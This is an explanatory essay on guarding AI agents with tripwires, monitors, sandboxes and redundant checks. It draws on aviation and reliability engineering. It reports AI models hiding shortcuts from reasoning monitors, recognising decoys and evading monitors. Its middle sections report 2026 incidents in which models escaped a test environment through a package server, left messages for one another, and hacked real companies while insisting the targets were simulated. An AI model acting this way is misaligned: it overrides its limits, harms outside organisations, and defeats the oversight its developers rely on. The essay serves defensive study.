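The impossibility theorems do not cover filters that read the inside of the model, such as probes, and a probe can notice things that an outside filter misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a collection of attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with an outside filter's than two outside filters' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one outside filter therefore stopped more attacks than combining two outside filters, and it took less compute. But if the developers retrain the LLM, they also have to retrain and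 retest the probe, even though its code has not changed.

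## Tripwires and alarms

A tripwire triggers a response when a simple condition is met, one that should hold only when something has gone wrong. Unlike an output filter, it does not need a test for harm, and nobody has a precise one.

Suppose a company puts a decoy file called "admin-passwords", which no honest task requires, on the server where an AI agent works. A one-line program raises an alarm whenever the agent opens the file, for whatever reason. The line is easy to check, but the designers have four decisions to make:

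1. They choose a signal, here any attempt to open the file.
2. They set a threshold. One attempt might seem enough, but the nightly backup program opens every file, so they have to exempt it. An agent that can run the backup program can then read the file without causing an alarm.
3. They decide how the alarm travels. It needs a route that the agent cannot block and a record that the agent cannot erase.
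4. They decide who or what acts on it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions automated safeguards and human review. A program can pause the agent in milliseconds. A person might take an hour, but can find out what happened before stopping anything.

The threshold is harder to set when the signal is a quantity. If the agent normally uploads up to 50 megabytes an hour, the designers might set the alarm at 100. An agent that keeps to 99 can then send out 2.4 gigabytes a day unnoticed. A threshold of 60 would allow less, but the alarm would go off whenever someone gave the agent an unusually large job.

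### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate tripwire goes off mostly for harmless ones. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, one of which is harmful, and the tripwire catches 99% of harmful actions but also goes off for 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it would produce about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones a day.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

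Share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With one harmful action in a million, the formula gives:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million actions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 10 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1 | 33% |

Even perfect detection makes alarms barely more trustworthy. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate must be about as low as the rate of harmful actions.

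The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the harmful cases are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits the performance of programs that look for break-ins on computer systems, and that the rate they need may be too low to achieve. This is a good argument for tripwires. A tripwire on a file that no legitimate task needs might cause one false alarm in a million actions. That rate is much harder to achieve with a learned classifier that has to score every action.

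A tripwire that falls short of this soon exhausts the people who investigate its alarms. Investigating 1,000 alarms at five minutes each takes 83 hours, a full working day for about ten people, who will find at most one harmful action. UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detection system. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting before responding.

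Waiting allows time for a second check. If an independent check with the same error rates examined the 1,000 alarms, it would leave about two, one false and one real. But the two checks may not be independent, because an odd but harmless action that sets off one may well set off the other. Some harms also happen too fast for a second check. The Therac-25 gave its fatal overdoses in under a second.

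### The A340's ignored fuel warning

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, adding exemptions or requiring confirmation, but each change creates a new way for the tripwire to miss real danger. A confirmation requirement contributed to a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005.

On this type of aircraft, two fuel computers move fuel from the other tanks into the four that feed the engines. One is in charge and the other stands by. Barnett (2007), in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, reconstructed the flight for Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (times are in UTC):

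1. At 19:34, about three hours after take-off, the computer in charge lost its ability to operate the pumps and valves or send warnings. It stayed in charge, probably because the other computer was in worse condition.
2. The crew received no warning that the transfers had stopped. They looked at the fuel display six times during the night, for about 12 seconds at most, without noticing that the fuel was in the wrong tanks.
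3. At 02:58, the tank for engine 1 fell to 1,000 kilograms, the threshold for the main low-fuel warning. Only the computer in charge could send that warning.
4. A few minutes later, the tank reached the threshold for a backup warning from a separate device. The warning computer ignored the backup, because its program used that signal only if both fuel computers had failed, and one was still sending data.
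5. At 03:28, the tank ran dry and engine 1 lost power. Engine 4 began to fail a few minutes later.

The aircraft still had about 27 tonnes of fuel on board when engine 1 stopped. The commander opened the valves that let the engines share fuel, which saved engine 4, and the aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

Barnett inferred from the backup device's design, and from later tests that found no fault in it, that the device sent its signal. Its threshold was between 704 and 840 kilograms, depending on the fuel's density. The tank was losing about 33 kilograms a minute, so the backup warning could have given the crew 21 to 25 minutes to act.

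Barnett gives no reason for the rule that silenced the backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a plausible but unconfirmed one. It suggests that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data than the backup and can judge fuel levels more accurately. The rule made an independent tripwire depend on the condition of the computers it was supposed to back up.

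Crews and mechanics had also grown used to fault messages from the fuel computers, which appeared on about half of all flights. Usually two internal clocks had drifted apart, and a reset fixed the problem. Most crews did not record the messages, and maintenance staff largely ignored them. Both computers had needed a reset at the gate before this flight. Barnett did not think the clock fault alone could explain the emergency, but such frequent messages give a crew little reason to suspect a new problem.

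Airbus later rewired the system so that either the fuel computers or the backup device could trigger the low-fuel warning. A software update made the fault messages rare. European rules already required independent low-fuel warnings on small aeroplanes and on helicopters, but not on large airliners.

Littlewood and Rushby think a better tripwire would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. The distribution went wrong hours before any tank was low, and monitoring it seems unlikely to cause false alarms. A false alarm would also have done little harm, because the pilots would only have had to run their usual checks.

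They contrast this with American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, where the false alarm was itself dangerous. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as impossible and therefore as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover control. The designers had chosen a poor signal and made it trigger a drastic response. The monitor worked exactly as specified, so proving its code correct would not have helped.

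### Tripwires for AI systems

An AI system, unlike fuel, might try to avoid a sensor. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described tripwires for AI, in which developers test a system, possibly without its knowledge, and a mechanism shuts it down at any sign of dangerous activity. One example is an internet connection that looks unprotected but actually leads to an off switch. Bostrom expected tripwires to be useful mainly during development, and doubted that they could restrain a superintelligence, which might find a way around anything people had devised.

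Much weaker systems can also make a tripwire useless. A tripwire works only if the guarded system still produces the signal when it is dangerous. An agent may leave decoy password files alone because it learned from its training data that companies put them on their servers. Training can also remove the signal from a system that has no information about any tripwire.

Suppose developers build 100 versions of a model. Sixty are safe, 30 are dangerous and set off a tripwire, and 10 are dangerous but do not set it off. If the developers discard every version that sets it off, the share of dangerous versions falls from 40% to 14%, but the tripwire cannot detect the 10 dangerous ones that remain. Training that rewards a model for not setting off an alarm works similarly, through many small adjustments.

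Google reported a case of this in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search that text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to pass a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone tracking only that figure. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could have caught about 89% of shortcuts before the mistake and about 64% after it.

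Google gave the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback of this policy is that developers who see bad intentions in the reasoning have to correct the behaviour by some other means. If they train the reasoning to look better, they lose a way of finding out whether the behaviour has improved.

Written reasoning can also become less useful without anyone training against it. In May 2026, drawing on 25 interviews with experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of people's ability to oversee AI could erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than expected.

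One of these properties is that models must write out their work to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads reasoning can reveal little about a plan the model never needs to write down. AISI also found that recent models avoid monitors better than earlier ones when researchers instruct them to. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

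These monitors are also much more complex than a one-line tripwire. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to review the actions and reasoning of another. Such a monitor can detect many more kinds of trouble than a decoy file can, but nobody can verify it completely.

### Signals that are harder to avoid

Signals that a harmful act does not require are the easiest for a system to stop producing. An agent can carry out a plan without describing it in writing. But to copy 500 gigabytes of data to an outside computer, it has to send close to 500 gigabytes across the network. A counter in the network equipment can measure that traffic whatever the agent writes, as long as the agent cannot alter the counter. The Therac-20's interlocks had the same advantage because they monitored the beam itself.

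Such a counter should track the total as well as the hourly rate. An agent that sent one gigabyte a day might copy all the data in 500 days without ever exceeding an hourly limit. The counter would not protect a 20-character password, which would be too small to notice among the agent's ordinary messages. Physical signals can also come late. By the time an A340's tank is low, the fuel has been in the wrong place for hours.

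Decoys work better when the agent cannot tell them from real files. Suppose ten of the 1,000 files on a server are decoys and an agent looking for secrets opens 200 files at random. The chance that it misses all ten is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the tripwire will probably catch it. If the agent can recognise the decoys, it can open all 990 real files without setting off the alarm. A decoy that resembles real files is therefore more useful than one with a tempting name, but honest agents will also open it more often, which causes more false alarms.

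Developers can also avoid using some tripwires to train a model or to choose between versions of it, much as teachers keep exam questions secret. This takes discipline, because each time a team changes a model in response to a tripwire and then repeats the same test, the tripwire becomes a little less informative, even if training includes no formal penalty for setting it off.

### When a tripwire stays silent

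A tripwire may stay silent because nothing is wrong, because it is broken, or because the guarded system has avoided it. Operators can check that it works by occasionally opening the decoy file themselves and confirming that the alarm arrives and that someone acts on it. But this cannot show that a dangerous agent would open the file.

AISI's research gives a reason for doubt, since it found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent would steal passwords if it could. The team leaves a decoy where such an agent would open it nine times out of ten, unless it recognised the decoy, and where a safe agent would never open it. The agent leaves the file alone. How far this should reassure the team depends on how often a dangerous agent would see through the test:

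| Chance that a dangerous agent recognises the decoy | Chance that the agent is dangerous, after it leaves the file alone |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the second row, a dangerous agent opens the file with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and leaves it alone with probability 0.82. The probability that an agent is dangerous, given that it left the file alone, is therefore 0.1 × 0.82 / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9) = 8.4%. Repeating the test helps only if the agent might be fooled the next time, because an agent that recognises every decoy of this kind will pass every repeat.

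An alarm would be much stronger evidence than the absence of one, because in this example a safe agent never opens the file. A team can therefore reasonably stop an agent when a good tripwire goes off, but it should not give the agent wider access just because no tripwire has gone off.

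## Sandboxes

A team that has no good reason to trust an agent can still limit what the agent can reach. A sandbox sets those limits in advance, so it can prevent harm even if nobody notices anything wrong. It works because an ordinary program can do little by itself except calculate. To read a file or send a message, the program has to make a request to more privileged software, and the sandbox controls what happens to that request.

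### One request from a container

Suppose an AI agent runs a program that tries to read a file called `/report.txt`. The program is in a container, a common kind of sandbox on servers that run the Linux operating system:

1. The program makes a system call to the Linux kernel.
2. A filter compares the type of call with a list. Opening a file is on the list, so the request goes ahead. Loading a new device driver is not, so the kernel would refuse it.
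3. The kernel looks up the name in a file tree that belongs to this container. In that tree, `/report.txt` might mean the file that the rest of the computer knows as `/containers/7/report.txt`. The payroll files elsewhere on the disk have no name in the tree, so the program has no way to ask for them.
4. The kernel's file system and disk driver fetch the data, and the kernel copies it into the program's memory.

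The list and the file tree are simple, but the Linux kernel, which enforces them, has 26 million lines of code. Any one computer uses only part of that code. A typical filter leaves about 300 types of system call open, and each runs kernel code. A fault in the code behind any of them could give the agent's program the kernel's own privileges, and the program could then bypass the list and the tree.

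### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, called the guest. When the agent's program opens `/report.txt`, the guest's kernel handles the system call. It finds the file on a virtual disk and requests, say, block 5,120. The processor then pauses the guest and passes control to the virtual machine monitor, a program on the real computer. The monitor checks that the disk has such a block, fetches it and lets the guest continue. It handles only numbered blocks, not file names or permissions. An agent that took over the guest's kernel could still request only blocks from the guest's own virtual disk.

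The size of a monitor depends largely on how many devices it imitates. QEMU, which can imitate many kinds of computer, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Amazon's Firecracker started with five devices: a disk, a network card, a channel to the host computer, a serial port and a keyboard controller used only to stop the machine. Its engineers reported in 2020 that it had about 50,000 lines. It also relies on KVM, a part of the Linux kernel with about 120,000 more. Together they are not much smaller than GCOS III, which Anderson's panel considered far too large to analyse. But a filter restricts Firecracker to 24 types of system call, so an attacker who took over the monitor would still be limited to those.

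### Software fault isolation and RockSalt

Software fault isolation confines code that runs inside another program and shares its memory. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) traces the idea to a 1993 design by Robert Wahbe and colleagues, which gives the confined code all the addresses that begin with a certain prefix. Suppose the prefix is the digit 2, with addresses written in hexadecimal. Before each write whose destination is in doubt, extra instructions force the address into the permitted range:

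safe address = (address AND 0FFFFFFF) OR 20000000

A write aimed at 7ABCDEF0 then goes to 2ABCDEF0. It may spoil the confined program's own data, but it cannot touch anything outside.

The sandbox has to ensure that the extra instructions are present and that the program cannot jump past them. This is difficult on x86 processors because their instructions vary in length, and the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted code in the Chrome browser, therefore divided code into 32-byte bundles. As *The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead* (2018) explains, a small checker examined the code before it could run. It confirmed that every instruction was valid and that none crossed from one bundle into the next. Any jump to a calculated address had to come after an instruction in the same bundle that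 made the address safe. The checker was fewer than 600 statements of C, and nobody had to trust the compiler that produced the program.

In 2012 Greg Morrisett and colleagues published RockSalt, a replacement for the checker in Google's Native Client. Its core was under 100 lines of C, plus automatically generated tables for recognising instructions. They built a formal model of a large part of the x86 instruction set and proved that, in this model, no program that passes the check can leave its sandbox. To test the model, they ran millions of instructions both in it and on real processors and compared the results. Few sandbox checkers are better examples of safety resting on simplicity, because RockSalt's code is short, its task is precise and the proof covers every program it might accept.

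Users of Native Client depended on more than the checker, however. *Isolation Without Taxation* (2021) cites reports of two faults, one in the code that handled signals from the operating system and one in the code that switched between the sandbox and its host. The signal fault let programs escape the inner of Chrome's two sandboxes. Both faults were in the code surrounding the checker, so a proof about the checker could not have prevented them.

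Newer designs make the check easier. Unlike Native Client, the one in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) does not depend on special sequences of instructions, so its developers could verify the rules with a tool that analyses each permitted instruction. But according to the 2025 fault-injection study, such sandboxes have had "little to no rigorous testing". The study's tests imitate an attacker who already controls everything inside the sandbox, which is the right assumption for a guard over untrusted code.

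### Counting entry points

The three kinds of sandbox differ enormously in size:

| Sandbox | Approximate size of the trusted code | Ways for confined code to make a request |
|---|---|---|
| Linux container | The kernel, up to 26 million lines | About 300 types of system call |
| Firecracker virtual machine | 50,000 lines, 120,000 in KVM, and the parts of the host's kernel they use | Five devices at first, and the processor events that KVM handles |
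| Software fault isolation with RockSalt | Under 100 lines and generated tables, plus the host program | Whatever functions the host program offers |

The number of entry points can be misleading, because some allow far more than others. In WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code, a program has to list every outside function it uses, and the host controls which of them to supply. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) applies this to AI workflows with a check that rejects any program whose list includes a function that could affect the outside world. The check takes about 40 microseconds. A program that passes can only return a description of an action, such as a web request, which an interpreter outside the sandbox then either carries out or refuses.

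McCann's design makes the sandbox very easy to check, but it moves the hard decision to the interpreter. A web request is a single type of action, but it may be able to reach any public website. McCann's handwritten proofs also have not been machine-checked, and the tests covered four programs.

### Faults in narrow interfaces

In April 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a fault in a virtual machine monitor that companies were using in production. The monitor's developers had written it in a memory-safe language, which normally prevents a program from writing outside its own data. Such languages also offer "unsafe" operations without this protection, and a monitor cannot avoid them because hardware works with raw memory addresses (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). A mistake in one of these operations let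 a guest write to the monitor's memory on the host computer. An attacker could easily have used it to crash the host's side of the system, but the model did not manage to produce a working escape.

Carlini and colleagues did not name the monitor. On the same day, AWS announced a fix for a fault of this kind in Firecracker (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026) and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. It was probably the same fault, though neither company's announcement confirms this. The Firecracker fault was in an optional way of connecting devices and did not affect the older default or any AWS service.

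If the two faults are the same, the case is good evidence for narrow interfaces, because users who left the option off were safe from a mistake that nobody yet knew about. The option exists partly for speed. Lean's developers also extended their kernel for speed, and those extensions caused many of its soundness bugs.

A sandbox's permitted exits need as much scrutiny as its walls. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment with no direct internet access. The only permitted exit was an internal server for installing software packages. A package server is a large program with many functions, and this one had its own internet access. The models found an unknown flaw in the server, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),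 agents also used the server to leave messages for one another. OpenAI is now building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access further.

Known weaknesses are an even greater danger, because frontier models can often escape test containers that have planted faults or common configuration mistakes.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers announced two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that leaked data across boundaries even when the code enforcing those boundaries was correct. To save time, a modern processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect these traces by timing its own operations.

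Suppose a program returns an item from a list only if the item's number is below 100. A test or a proof would confirm that it refuses a request for item 5,000. But the processor might start reading whatever is stored at that position before it has finished comparing 5,000 with 100. It then cancels the read, and the program correctly returns nothing, but the read leaves a trace.

Meltdown let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on most Intel processors then in use. Spectre affected nearly all fast processors and could cross boundaries inside a single program, such as those that software fault isolation creates. Both are assumption failures. RockSalt's model describes the result of each instruction but not its timing, so its theorem would remain true while secrets leaked. seL4's confidentiality proof excludes timing for the same reason. The covert channels in the early security kernels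 needed a Trojan horse to send the secret, whereas Spectre can leak data from a program that contains no hidden code.

The sandbox's checks had no mistake to correct, so operating-system developers instead moved most of the kernel's memory out of reach while ordinary programs were running. Google's Chrome put different websites into separate processes. These changes caused some loss of speed or used some extra memory, and processor makers have had to deal with related flaws since. A team can avoid much of the problem by running untrusted code on a separate computer that holds no secrets.

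### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

The year's most widespread sandbox failure had little to do with the isolation code. AI companies test their models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built such exercises for several companies. Anthropic's Claude models received prompts saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

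In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which models reached real systems. They took place over seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |
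| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software | Kept stating that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually concluded that they were real and stopped |

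Mythos 5's package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

Anthropic reports that these models reached the internet through "an open path", which existed because of a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. None of them broke out of a sandbox. The incidents were environment failures, like the extra door in Rushby's office, so they provide no evidence about how well the isolation would have held if set up as intended.

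The July report attributed the attacks mainly to this mistake, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence with bias and pursued the task recklessly. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of its reruns.

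This makes the configuration more important, because the team could not count on the model to stop at a boundary that the sandbox did not enforce. Stating in the prompt that there was no internet access could not replace an enforced boundary. Anthropic now advises testers to write instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of stating that no access exists.

### The same mistake at Google and Meta

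Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, during tests that Irregular ran. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the exercise's fictional target again shared its name with a real company. The model got into one company's system by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials from a public repository. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real.

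In August, Meta had confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a similar case had occurred. Meta's model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service after Irregular's misconfiguration gave the model internet access. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, not a "sandbox escape".

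These cases are a common-cause failure rather than three independent failures. The three developers had different models and safety training, but all depended on one firm's test environments. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on the tests' procedures and safeguards. Irregular has since said it fixed all the known problems on its side.

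The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident in July. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A sandbox can enforce a decision to allow internet access, but it cannot limit the agent to appropriate uses of that access. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour, so monitoring the traffic worked even though the sandbox had no rule to enforce.

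### Checking the configuration

Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic and Irregular learned of the mistake only in July, although the earliest incident dates from January. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

Waiting for signs of harm is a poor way to discover an open connection. Of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, six led to the three incidents it found, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a team that completed 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of seeing no incident. The rate among runs with an open connection may be higher, since Anthropic counted every run in which it thought access was possible.

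A direct test is much faster, and one successful connection would have revealed the mistake in seconds. Before an exercise starts, a short program inside the sandbox can try to contact an internet server that the team controls. If the server replies, the team does not start the exercise. No reply could also mean that the server is down, so the team should first check that it answers a computer outside the sandbox. The program has to try every type of connection that the sandbox might allow, and the team has to repeat the test whenever someone changes the configuration.

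Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken through its sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside. This suggests that a sandbox's setup can be less reliable than its isolation code, though Anthropic was examining its own tools. Pirch and colleagues likewise found that running popular AI agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

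Fail-safe defaults would also reduce the number of settings that people have to get right. If a sandbox has no network connection until someone adds one, forgetting to do so merely leaves the agent unable to work.

### Physical disconnection

A team can also use a computer without wireless hardware and unplug its network cable. An inspector can confirm this by looking, and no mistaken setting or flaw in a package server can restore the connection. All the real-world break-ins in these tests went through a network, so disconnecting the computer completely would have prevented them.

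Disconnecting a sandbox is often inconvenient, however, because the model under test usually runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic's rules therefore allow a sandbox one outside connection, to the model itself. To remove that connection too, the developer would have to install the model on the isolated network and protect it from theft there. The team can copy any software the test needs onto the machine beforehand, which avoids the need for the kind of server that OpenAI's models exploited.

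People still have to carry files into a sandbox that has no network connection and carry results out, and an attack can travel with those files. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers had no internet connection. It probably got in on a USB drive.

These drawbacks may be acceptable for a short test of a dangerous ability. But an agent that answers email or books travel has to be online, so its operators should allow only the network addresses it needs, test from inside the sandbox that it can't reach any others, and monitor how much data it sends to the allowed ones.

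## Calculating how much a simple guard adds

An agent in a sandbox may also have an output filter and a counter on its network traffic. Suppose tests show that each misses one harmful act in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only one harmful act in a million gets past both. That is correct only if the two fail independently, meaning that a harmful act that escapes the filter is no more likely than any other to escape the counter. At the Salem nuclear plant, the failures of two circuit breakers of the same design were far from independent. Many engineers hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently.

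### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and each had to pass 200 tests before running on a million more. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

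The programs were individually good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 got more than 99.9% of the tests right. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests if their failures had been independent. The actual number was 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Some pairs were far worse than that average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 0.3 tests, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed, so it could never have backed it up. Another pair, with 9,656 and 1,149 failures, failed together on 15 tests, close to the 11 that independence predicts. Nobody could have identified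 which pair shared so many failures from the programs' separate records.

The programmers had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which gives the wrong answer for nearly equal angles when a computer rounds its numbers. Several had to check whether three points lie on a line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and at least two programmers forgot one of those angles. The student with the most experience of similar systems made several of the shared mistakes.

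Two programs can therefore fail together because some demands are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each program fails on 10% of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula. If a and b are the two programs' probabilities of failure on demand, then:

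P(both fail) = a × b + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the chances that a program of each kind fails on a particular demand. Their covariance, Cov, is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both kinds.

Engineers can rarely measure the covariance when it matters. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a million demands, a tester would need about three million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must be extremely reliable.

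### The experiment repeated with AI

Writing many versions of a program now takes little effort. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which produced 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

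Using different programming languages hardly helped. By Shape of Code's count, at least two programs failed together on 426 tests in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust. There were only 429 such tests altogether, so at least two programs in each language must have failed on at least 416 of them. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

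Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 tests, and a group of three with a majority vote failed on 131. About two thirds of all possible groups never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on only about 0.3 tests.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%. If the same model writes a system and its guard, the two will probably share some faults.

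Diversity can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby point to Airbus flight controls, which have apparently had no critical failure where the designers used diverse software. But nobody can calculate how much a particular pair gains from being different.

### A guard that may have no faults

One of the two had faced this difficulty in the early 1990s, when assessing the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody thought so much software could plausibly be free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. It is simple enough for engineers to argue that its design contains no dangerous faults.

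Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. For A, they use the probability of failure on demand, pA. For B, they use the probability of imperfection, pB, which is the chance that there is any demand at all on which B would fail dangerously. On a randomly selected demand, there are four possibilities:

| Channel A | Channel B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Perfect | Safe |
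| Works | Imperfect | Safe, because A acts |
| Fails | Perfect | Safe, because B acts |
| Fails | Imperfect | Possible failure |

They assume the worst about the last row, namely that an imperfect B always fails when A does. This gives:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here, although it was not for Knight and Leveson's programs. A failure by A suggests that the demand is hard, so a faulty B is more likely to fail on it too, but the bound already assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does. The demand cannot affect whether B has a fault, because the engineers settled that when they built B. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing a ball from each of two urns, one filled with demands and the other with programs that the same engineers might have written.

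"Perfect" has to mean free of dangerous failures. If it only meant meeting a specification, the third row of the table could be false.

### Common causes set the floor

In practice nobody knows pA or pB, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the task is equally likely to be easy or difficult. If it is easy, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001. If it is difficult, they are 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 0.00001. But the average of pA × pB over the two cases is 0.000018, nearly twice as high, because pA and pB are both higher when the task is difficult.

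Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only good reason for such a link is worry about common causes, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding of what the system must prevent. They put all of that worry into one number, C, and assume that both channels fail whenever a common cause is present:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

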